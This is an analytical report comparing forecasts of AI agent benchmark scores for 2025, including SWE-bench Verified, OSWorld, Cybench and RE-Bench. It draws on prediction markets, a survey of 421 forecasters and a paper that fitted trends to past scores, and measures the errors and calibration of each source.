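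The play-money version on Manifold stayed open. By October 2025, its 51 traders put 59% on the correct range and 31% on 85–90%, for a median of about 83%. Some of their comments explain the fall. One trader had argued early on that agents would soon be good enough for the result to depend on how many tasks were faulty. The trader thought the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of tasks were faulty, but probably not if 7% were. Others then pointed out that the top score on the leaderboard hadn't changed for two months.

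In a separate Manifold market, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, the 17 traders before August gave a 54% chance to a top score of 85–95% and a 37% chance to 70–84%. In October, with the record at about 74%, one trader saw no reason to expect a "magical 11% leap" in three months. The record rose by six points in November, but the 11-point leap did not happen.

### OSWorld at the end of 2025

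The forecasts for computer use were more accurate, and people made them well in advance. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 70.8% for the best OSWorld score, with an interquartile range of 62.3–80.1%. The median was 1.8 points below the corrected result of 72.6% and 4.5 points above the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported. Forecasting no change from the question's starting score of 24.5% would have given an error of 48 points. The median then changed little, to 72.3% in June with 11 forecasters and 71.9% in the last estimate with 12.

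The frozen cash prices show that Manifold's traders spread their money over the whole range in February. By the time the play-money market resolved in January 2026, its 34 traders were far more certain.

| Best OSWorld score | 24.5–40% | 40–50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash price, 12 February 2025 (9 traders) | 5% | 9% | 11% | 18% | 21% | 24% | 13% |
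| Last play-money price (34 traders) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2% | 7% | 83% | 4% | 1.9% |

The highest-priced range on Manifold in February was 80–90%, which turned out to be too high. The median is more informative. The prices of the four ranges below 70% add up to 43%, which puts the median about a third of the way into the 70–80% range, at roughly 73%. Manifold's nine traders therefore largely agreed with Metaculus' ten forecasters, and both groups were within two points of the result.

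They were partly lucky that AI Digest settled the question by scores on the revised tasks. After those tasks came out in July 2025, traders were promised in Manifold's comments that the original benchmark would count, or that the market would be cancelled if nobody could estimate a score for it. Such an estimate would have been hard to make, because the revision raised some scores and lowered others. According to another comment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original tasks and about 36% on the revised ones, while an OpenAI agent's score fell from 36% to about 31%.

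### Cybench and RE-Bench at the end of 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, eight forecasters had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The result of 82% was 11.7 points above their median of 70.3% and just above their middle half of 59.3–80%. The students came much closer in February, with 81.2%, as did the seven traders in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, whose prices imply a median of about 81%. But the traders were very unsure, giving a 19% chance of a perfect score and a 12% chance of 47.5% or less, which would have meant almost no progress.

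The students may have been right about Cybench only because they were optimistic in general. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* lists their other forecasts, including a score of 72.5% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), their median forecast was 1.45 and the result was 1.13. They also gave a 4.7% probability to an average score above 2, although the estimated maximum is 1.82.

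The forecast on the public version of the RE-Bench question became less accurate over time, which is rare. Its median in February 2025, with 12 forecasters, was 1.25, or 0.12 too high. The last estimate in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), with 16 forecasters, was 0.933, or 0.20 too low. Developers rarely published RE-Bench scores, so forecasters probably took the lack of news as a sign that there had been no progress. One trader in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* could offer nothing better than that Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to score around 0.7.

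### Forecasts of dates

In February 2025, the median date given by the nine forecasters on the 75% question was 29 July 2025. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above 75% in November. The forecast was therefore between a few days and four months too early.

The median forecast from 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was 21 September 2025. Agents passed 90% sometime between late February and early June 2026, so this forecast was five to nine months too early. The median dates for 75% and 90% are only 54 days apart, but agents took at least three months to get from 75% to 90%. Different groups answered the two questions, so some of that difference may be chance, but the forecasters don't seem to have expected progress to slow near the top of the scale.

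Five traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* later put 41% on 2026 and 23% on 2027, with 4% still on 2025, which implies a median in early 2027. If the disputed score of 95.5% is genuine, agents passed 95% in June 2026, and this smaller group made the opposite mistake by forecasting too late a date.

Time horizon attracted more interest. In September 2025, GPT-5 held the record at 2 hours 17 minutes, and 13 traders were betting in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*. Their prices imply a median between 11 and 12 hours for models released by the end of August 2026. Reaching that median would require the time horizon to double about every five and a half months, which is shorter than the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had fitted. By February 2026 the market had 32 traders, and the median had risen only to about 13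 hours. The traders then put a 21% chance on 16 hours or more, a range where METR has since called its own measurements unreliable.

Some questions about dates can't be scored. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* offered only the four quarters of 2026 as answers, so its two traders had to assume that an agent would reach 95% that year. In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, 18 traders were still arguing in November 2025 about whether to compare new models with the record from four or six months earlier.

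### How much a group of 5 to 25 people can show

The forecasts made between December 2024 and February 2025 are the fairest to compare, since all had at least ten months to run. The number of people is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Result | Public Metaculus question | Harvard students | Manifold cash market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 79.8% (5) | 94.2% (10) | about 86% (15) |
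| OSWorld | 72.6% | 70.8% (10) | — | about 73% (9) |
| Cybench | 82% | 70.3% (8) | 81.2% (10) | about 81% (7) |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.25 (12) | 1.45 (10) | about 1.26 (6) |

This is a poor basis for ranking the two sites. If people's best guesses about a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, the median of $n$ randomly chosen people has a standard error of roughly $12.5/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 5.6 points for five people, 4 for ten and 2.5 for 25. Five people came within 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, but a different five could easily have been five points off. Metaculus gives extra weight to recent forecasts, which increases this error. The 14-point gap between the five and the students is about twice what chance would typically produce, so the students probably held a different view. They belonged to one club and answered in the same week, and they also knew about o3.

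Eight of these Metaculus forecasts came with a 25th and a 75th percentile: the SWE-bench question for 2024, the two dates, and five of the forecasts in the table. The result fell inside that range in four cases and outside it in four, one of them narrowly. This matches what good calibration would produce, since a range that covers half of the probability should contain the result about half the time. But eight is a small sample, and most of the results came from the same few models.

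The OSWorld forecasts are the strongest reason to take such small groups seriously. Two groups using different methods came within two points of the result ten months in advance, when no agent had yet scored close to 70%. The 421 survey respondents were much further off, with a median of 60%. However, the two groups may have shared members, and anyone who forecast in February had seen a few more weeks of progress than most survey respondents.

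## The 2025 survey of 421 forecasters

When AI Digest opened its survey on 30 November 2024, people were arguing about whether progress from "scaling", or training models with ever more computing power, was stalling. AI Digest asked them to record their expectations for 2025 so that everyone could make better sense of what happened. Its director, Adam Binksmith, ran the survey with Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

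The survey had eleven questions. Five asked for the best score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were in areas such as hacking. The last two asked about AI companies' revenue and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Each benchmark question came with a short briefing on the tasks, how well people did on them and the best AI scores so far. Respondents gave a median and, if they wished, an 80% interval and a written explanation. Every question was optional, and the number of respondents fell from 380 on the first question, about RE-Bench, to 317 on the last.

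The survey restricted which reported scores counted. An agent's computing could cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task. The organisers could also adjust or disqualify a score if the model had substantially benefited from seeing the tasks in training, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, whose rules match the survey's. Lifland judged the results and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

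### Who answered

AI Digest reached people through its newsletter and posts, and according to Binksmith and colleagues, the survey may also have drawn followers of several well-known AI researchers who shared their own forecasts. In the survey's last week, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked readers to encourage any "AI public intellectuals" they knew to respond. Because the survey did not use random sampling, its respondents were people who already followed AI closely and were interested in forecasting it.

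The forecasters were mostly junior. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. This means that about 58% of all respondents had up to five years of experience, 15% had more, and 27% had none.

The survey also asked when there would be a 50% chance of "High Level Machine Intelligence", defined as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave 2030 or earlier, and 90% gave 2040 or earlier. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much less common elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks the respondents probably expected more near-term AI progress than almost anyone else in the world.

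As a group, the forecasters predicted scores that were too high on only one of the four agent benchmarks.

### Before and after o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher in coding and mathematics than any earlier model. The leaderboard ranks 413 people, of whom 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The survey therefore combines forecasts made before and after o3's scores were known, and the later forecasts were generally higher.

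FrontierMath has no agent tasks of the kind covered here, but it shows most clearly how mixing earlier and later forecasts can affect the median. o3 raised the record score from 2% to 24%, already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that this group's median was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, while the later group's was about 10 points above it. The combined median was 40%, close to the result although neither group's median was, and it would have been lower if more people had answered in the first three weeks.

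The o3 news was less direct evidence about the agent benchmarks. OpenAI had not published a Cybench score for o3, and the organisers did not accept o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who had seen that score could still use it to judge where scores were heading. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some written explanations still started from 55%. The median for SWE-bench Verified therefore combines forecasts from people who thought agents needed another 33 points to reach 88% and people who thought they needed 16.

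### The forecasts and the results

The table uses the error measures defined earlier. "Share of gain" means the share of the predicted gain that happened, and "skill" compares respondents with someone who repeated the starting score.

| | RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.60 | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 35% | 24.5% |
| Median forecast | 1.1 | 88% | 62% | 60% |
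| Result | 1.13 | 80.9% | 82% | 72.6% |
| Error | +0.03 | −7.1 points | +20 points | +12.6 points |
| Error in log-odds | +0.07 | −0.55 | +1.03 | +0.57 |
| Share of gain | 1.06 | 0.78 (0.56 from 71.7%) | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Skill | 0.94 | 0.73 (0.23 from 71.7%) | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The log-odds for RE-Bench are calculated with the estimated maximum score of 1.82 as 100%. Some respondents forecast scores above this maximum. Based on their explanations, Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the maximum, although the briefing gave an estimate of it for every task.

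The SWE-bench and OSWorld errors are in opposite directions. The OSWorld error is nearly twice as large in percentage points, but about the same size in log-odds. Respondents expected agents to fail 12% of SWE-bench tasks, and agents failed 19%, or 1.6 times as many. They expected agents to fail 40% of OSWorld tasks, which is 1.5 times the actual 27%. Which comparison is better depends on how hard the last SWE-bench tasks are. If 5% of all SWE-bench tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 95%, and the SWE-bench error grows to −0.78 in log-odds.

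The 88% forecast was also ambitious because the many models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the tasks at least once. The median respondent expected a single system to do slightly better with one attempt at each task.

The organisers and Epoch AI interpreted this miss differently. AI Futures Project called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow" and noted that its own scenario had made a similar mistake. Epoch AI thought that chance might explain the gap and that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of it. Scores published in 2026 favour Epoch AI's view, at least about how quickly scores rose. They indicate that agents reached the forecast level about two to five months late.

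Cybench is the outlier on every measure except time. Respondents expected agents to score 62%, and they scored 82%. The error was partly due to the briefing, which gave a starting score of 35% instead of 45%. A rise from 35% to 62% is 1.11 in log-odds, and the same rise from 45% leads to 71%, so a rough correction makes the forecast 11 points too low instead of 20. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the starting score, but Epoch AI found that some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extrapolated from past scores, so the right starting score would have helped them less.

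OSWorld results were further ahead of schedule than Cybench results. According to a comment on Manifold, CoAct-1 had reached 60.76% on OSWorld by early August 2025, nearly five months before the deadline. On Cybench, a single model in late November took agents from just below the forecast level to 20 points above it. Someone using the forecasts to plan would have had less warning of the change on OSWorld, even though the Cybench forecast was further from the final score.

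The briefings also gave human scores. The highest on RE-Bench was 1.27, based on the best of eight attempts at each task, with eight hours per attempt. On OSWorld, the students had completed 72.4% of the tasks. The median respondent expected agents to close about three-quarters of the gap to the human score on each benchmark within a year. Agents closed 79% of the gap on RE-Bench and all of it on OSWorld.

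### Were the respondents overconfident?

A little over a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid 80% interval.

| Benchmark | People who answered | Valid intervals | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |

Across the four benchmarks, 456 of the 552 intervals (83%) contained the actual result. This appears close to ideal, with intervals slightly too wide on three benchmarks and too narrow on Cybench. It is not evidence that forecasters were generally overconfident about agent benchmarks.

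The 86.6% coverage on RE-Bench isn't strong evidence of good judgement either. If a result lands near the middle of the crowd's forecasts, an interval misses it only if the person disagreed with the crowd and was also confident. Coverage should then exceed 80% even among people who judge their own uncertainty perfectly. The RE-Bench result was almost exactly at the median, so this coverage does not show that people should have given narrower intervals. About one in eight people still missed the result.

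On FrontierMath, by contrast, the combined median was very close to the result, but only 76.5% of the intervals contained it. The likely reason is that many people who answered before o3 was announced considered 40% far too high and gave intervals that stopped short of it.

The 85.8% coverage figure for OSWorld may predate the correction of the benchmark's result to 72.6%, because Epoch AI's appendix on coverage still uses 66.3%. The corrected result is further above the median, so fewer intervals probably contain it. If coverage on OSWorld fell by ten percentage points, the pooled figure would still be about 80%.

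The same respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid intervals contained it. Respondents may have been better at judging their uncertainty about benchmark scores than about revenue, or they may have had no special skill and three of the four agent benchmarks produced no great surprise.

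### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Comparing the forecasts with the actual scores could therefore show which group predicted the near future more accurately.

Neither the forecasters with short timelines nor those with long ones did noticeably better on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI found a mean score of −0.014 for the short-timeline group and +0.059 for the long-timeline group, on a leaderboard scale where higher is better and individual scores run from about −6 to 2. The p-value was 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. A correction to the OSWorld result would, if anything, have helped the group that forecast higher scores.

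Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the test treats each person as a separate piece of evidence even though they were all scored on the same five results. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so with a slightly different mix of benchmarks, either group could have been more accurate overall.

AI Futures Project tentatively argues that, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, the world is "naively" roughly on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, their median date. The comparison between the groups undercuts this argument, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well. The same reasoning would put the world on track for their later dates too.

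Someone may also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines for human-level AI, because they think the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and a year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement. Lifland's median for human-level AI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it will take several more decades.

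### Were they "mostly right"?

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were "mostly right about benchmark scores", and AI Futures Project concluded that they were "about right". Both judgements cover FrontierMath as well as the four agent benchmarks.

Epoch AI's description of the forecasts as "fairly close" is generous for the agent benchmarks alone. Epoch AI wrote its analysis before the OSWorld correction, when the error on that benchmark could reasonably be called "fairly close". With the corrected result, two of the three forecasts given as percentages were more than 12 points too low, and the three were 8.5 points too low on average. Respondents correctly expected agents to improve enormously in a year, and on every benchmark their forecasts were closer to the final result than the starting score was. But the median respondent expected computer-use agents to end the year well below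 the students' level on OSWorld, and the agents reached that level.

Sampling error probably explains little of these misses. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the median of 350 people would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a second survey of similar people would probably have given nearly the same answers. Much smaller groups on Metaculus came closer on all three percentage questions, and the survey was better only on RE-Bench. Groups this small may have been lucky, but their forecasts suggest that it was possible to do better.

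The best result in the survey is also the least certain, because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 on RE-Bench covers only five of the seven tasks. An average of 0.5 on the other two would have made its overall score 0.95, and an average of 1.5 would have made it 1.24, so the forecast could have been somewhat too high or somewhat too low. The SWE-bench Verified result is also uncertain under the organisers' rule about training data, because Claude Opus 4.5, which set the record, had memorised parts of the human solutions. If the organisers had lowered its score for this, forecasters would have overpredicted by more, though no one knows how much more.

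Because participants were self-selected, the survey cannot show that AI experts in general, let alone the public, would have forecast benchmark scores this well. It does suggest that less bullish groups' forecasts would have been further below the results on Cybench and OSWorld. Consistent with this, Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts underestimated it less.

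The comparison covers only one year, and its four results are not independent tests. Two came from Opus 4.5, and models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Binksmith and colleagues found a similar link among the forecasts, as people who gave high answers to one question mostly gave high answers to the rest. One more strong model that year, or one fewer, could have moved all the errors in the same direction.

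Ajeya Cotra, who answered the survey a week before o3, reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks. In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year, but about a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called the ones on software engineering "much too conservative".

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its results will add a second year to compare with the first.

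## Forecasts from fitted trends

Some survey respondents justified high SWE-bench forecasts by arguing that scores had reached the "steep part of the s-curve", according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn fitted an s-curve to past scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, a month after the survey closed. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, but not on any test of web or computer use.

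### From date to rating to score

At the start of 2025, only a handful of leading models had scores on any agent benchmark. Many different S-curves fit so few points, which makes it unreliable to forecast a benchmark's best score directly from its trend over time. Pimpale and colleagues therefore added an intermediate measure with far more data, the Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. The site converts these choices into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

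The first step is a straight line from the date $t$ to the rating $R$ of the best model at that date:

$$R(t) = a + b\,t$$

The second step is an S-curve from the rating to the benchmark score $s$:

$$s(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+kR)}}$$

Here $b$ is the yearly rise in the best rating, and $k$ sets how strongly the score responds to the rating. RE-Bench needs a curve with a higher maximum because its scores can exceed 1.

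As a hypothetical example, suppose the best model has a rating of 1300 and scores 40%, the best rating rises by 80 points a year, and each rating point adds 0.015 to the log-odds of the score. After one year, the log-odds have risen by 1.2 and the score is 69%. A second year adds another 1.2, but the score rises only to 88% because the curve flattens as the score approaches 100%.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives log-odds that rise linearly with time, so this method produces the same kind of curve as the direct method. Its advantage is that it can use more data. The ratings of leading models determine $b$, but weaker models tested on the benchmark also help determine $k$. However, the method assumes that the relationship between chat ratings and agent scores will stay the same.

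### The test on past models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods before choosing this one. Two predicted the score directly, one from the model's release date and the other from the amount of computing used to train it. The other four used one of these inputs to predict an intermediate measure, either the Arena rating or "PC-1", and then predicted the score from that. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks and captures about 80% of the variation in them.

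Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods, using earlier data to forecast results that were already known. The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The method that went from date to rating to score had an error of 0.095, where 1 is the full range of scores. The best of the six methods had an error of 0.082, and the method that went directly from date to score had an error of 0.125. They accepted the slightly larger error of the rating method because release dates and Arena ratings are public for most leading models, whereas developers often keep training details secret.

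A more serious weakness of the backtest is that the leaderboard's benchmarks are question-answering tests, which a model completes without tools or a series of steps. Good backtest results suggest that ratings can predict what a model knows and how well it reasons, but they provide little evidence about agents, whose scores also depend on the scaffold and on how much computing they use.

### Two levels of effort

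Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation to allow for the scaffold's effect on scores. Elicitation is the effort put into the scaffold, prompts and computing to get the best score from a model. For the low-elicitation forecast on SWE-bench Verified, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold of their own, without tuning it or giving the models extra computing. For the high-elicitation forecast, they used the best published scores. RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation forecast because METR had made little effort to improve its agents' scores.

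The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best results at the time. As before, the log-odds for RE-Bench treat the estimated maximum score of 1.82 as 100%.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points | −0.46 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.4% | +22.4 points | +1.01 |
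| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | +16 points | +0.85 |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.89 |

The paper's SWE-bench forecasts are slightly inconsistent. The main ones are 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, but one passage gives 55% and 85%, which would reduce the high-elicitation error to about 4 points. The low-elicitation forecast of 55% for Cybench was probably far too low as well, since Anthropic measured 82% even when averaging over single attempts.

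The two high-elicitation forecasts missed by 11 points on average, slightly more than the backtest error, but two forecasts are too few for that difference to mean much. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench missed by more than twice the backtest error.

### Simple scaffolds caught up

The 76.4% in the table comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard on which nearly all models run in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. When the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models themselves, Opus 4.5 came first with a similar score of 76.8%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

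Agents passed the forecast level well before January. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in the first half of 2025, scored 54.4% in Vals AI's test, and SWE-bench's maintainers announced a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent in July.

Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to score 33 points more than simple ones, but the actual gap was about 4.5 points. Developers had probably trained their models to do much of what a good scaffold used to do, such as planning a fix and checking it. This could also explain why the high-elicitation forecast was too high. Part of the rise in published scores during 2024 came from people building better scaffolds, and a curve fitted to those scores assumes that gain will continue. But a better scaffold can add little once a 100-line program gets most of the available score out of a model.

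The comparison is somewhat unfair to the low-elicitation forecast because that forecast excluded extra computing. A model like Opus 4.5 can reason at length before each action, whatever scaffold it runs in. In Vals AI's test, it used about a million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) and cost $1.05 per task. In 2024, the agents with simple scaffolds were mostly the same ones that used little computing, but this was no longer true by the end of 2025.

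### RE-Bench passed its forecast within weeks

Agents reached the RE-Bench forecast sooner than any other. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026. A month after they published the forecast, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025 matched it, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). By 1 August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported 0.96 for a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

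The final result of 1.13 comes from Google's test of the model in November, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google used METR's scaffold with minimal changes, which fits the idea of low elicitation, but it scored the agent on 16 two-hour attempts at each task and counted only the best attempt on most tasks. (To reduce the role of luck, Google made 24 attempts and repeatedly drew 16 at random.) Pimpale and colleagues may not have had such a generous procedure in mind, so some of the 0.40 error could come from the number of attempts.

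Google also left out the two tasks that need internet access. On three of the five remaining tasks, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models. It roughly doubled their scores on the other two: predicting how the best training settings change with model size, and speeding up a training program. A smooth curve can't predict a jump like that, and with so few tasks, the jump has a large effect on the average.

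### When would agents reach 90%?

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach certain scores, and gave 95% intervals for the dates. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which involves drawing a random sample from the original data, with some models appearing several times and others not at all, and refitting the curves. They did this 10,000 times and recorded the date each time.

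| Score | Forecast date | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | Late February to early June 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | January 2028 | — | By 1 September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | Perhaps February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench, low elicitation | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | August to November 2025 |

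Agents probably passed 90% within about a month of the first forecast date, since the website Insidejob already listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026. The 13 Metaculus forecasters who answered the same question had predicted September 2025.

The same curve was 6 points too high in January and almost exactly on time two months later because the record stayed at 80.9% all winter and then jumped past 90%. The curve's forecast for April would have been a few points too low.

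The forecast date for simple scaffolds was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, ten models in Vals AI's test had scored above 90% with mini-SWE-agent, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97%. Vals AI also measured 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which supports the disputed score Digital Applied had reported for it.

Anthropic left out five Cybench tasks when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the model would have solved at least one of them, agents reached 90% on Cybench ten months earlier than forecast and two months before the start of the forecast's 95% interval. Otherwise, the date remains unknown.

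On RE-Bench, Google's scores put the crossing between 1 August and mid-November 2025, more than a year earlier than forecast but just inside the interval. The interval spans nearly eight years, from 16 months before the forecast date to more than six years after it, so containing the result is only weak evidence of accuracy. This method naturally produces lopsided intervals, because a slight change in the line's slope can delay the crossing by years but bring it forward only by months.

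At least two of the three intervals therefore contained the result. More importantly, bootstrapping measures only the uncertainty that comes from having few models. All 10,000 fits assumed a straight line followed by an S-curve, so the intervals did not account for a change in the trend itself.

### The curve and the crowd

The survey respondents and the fitted trend gave almost the same answers on two of the three benchmarks.

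| Benchmark | Fitted trend | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The agreement in February 2025 between the formula and the 421 respondents was only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Both relied on much the same published scores, and some respondents were extrapolating too, so the two forecasts were liable to largely the same errors. Averaging them would have left the error at about 7 points on SWE-bench and 18 on Cybench.

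The trend did slightly better on Cybench, but was still 16 points too low. Epoch AI found that many survey respondents who explained their forecasts expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because such scores would attract scrutiny. Pimpale and colleagues made no adjustment for this and still forecast too low a score, so reluctance to publish was probably not the main reason the crowd's forecast was too low.

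On RE-Bench, the crowd was far more accurate than the trend, with an error of 0.03 against 0.40. The trend implied a rise of 0.12 in a year from the survey's starting score of 0.61, but the actual rise was 0.52. The errors differed partly because the survey allowed many attempts at each task, whereas the trend described agents that nobody had tried hard to improve.

The respondents could also consider information beyond the past scores. Epoch AI reports that people who forecast 1.2 or more expected developers to optimise heavily for this kind of task and thought its quick feedback suited the new reasoning models. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, but their extrapolations differed, so extrapolating did not necessarily lead to an answer of 0.73.

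### The warning about reasoning models

Pimpale and colleagues had identified the likely problem themselves. Almost all of their data came from models that had improved mainly through more training on text. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was a new kind of model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their high-elicitation data included one agent based on o1, the only model in the data that used extra computing to reason. They warned that even their high-elicitation forecasts could be too low, and some of them believed the forecasts were.

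The warning proved correct for Cybench, RE-Bench and simple scaffolds on SWE-bench, but wrong for the best SWE-bench agents. Other data also suggest that the trend changed. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the best score would have risen from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 to about 144 in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 145 by the end of March 2025.

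A faster rise could have affected either step of the method. Ratings may have climbed above the straight line, or agents may have become better at their tasks than their chat ratings implied. In the data Pimpale and colleagues used, o1 had an Arena rating of 1335. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro, eleven months after o1's full release. If the two ratings were strictly comparable, people would prefer Gemini 3 Pro's answer to o1's 72% of the time. They aren't, because Arena ratings depend on which other models are in the pool at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from each step.

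Pimpale and colleagues could not easily have fitted the new trend instead. In February 2025 there were only a few reasoning models, and a line through two or three points would have been little better than a guess. They had plenty of data on the older trend, which might have been ending, but almost none on its possible replacement. They could have published a second, faster scenario next to the first, which would at least have shown readers how much the forecast depended on the choice of trend.

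A later forecast started from the faster trend and was still too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which covers more than agent tasks, would be 169 at the end of the year. This was almost a pure extrapolation, since the best score was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page that compares that model with others, now lists a best score of 173. It also gives Gemini 3 Pro 153 points, not the 154 Cotra started from, so the scale may have shifted slightly. The best score is at least 4 points above her forecast, or about three months of progress at the rate she assumed.

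## Forecasts by scenario authors and named individuals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional company whose agents take over more and more of its AI research. According to the online edition (AI Futures Project, 2025), its forecasts up to the end of 2026 also rely heavily on extending straight lines through past computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The footnotes on 2025 and early 2026 contain five forecasts of agents' benchmark scores.

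| Forecast | Period | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% (August 2025) | −10.5 points |
| 65% on OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 60.8% (by early August 2025) | −4.2 points |
| 80% on OSWorld | Early 2026 | 72.6% (end of 2025), 85.4% (June 2026) | On time or a few months late |
| 85% on Cybench | Early 2026 | At least 87.5% (February 2026) | At least +2.5 points |
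| 1.3 on RE-Bench | Early 2026 | 1.13 on five of seven tasks (November 2025) | −0.17, if nobody has beaten that score |

### Coding too high, computer use close

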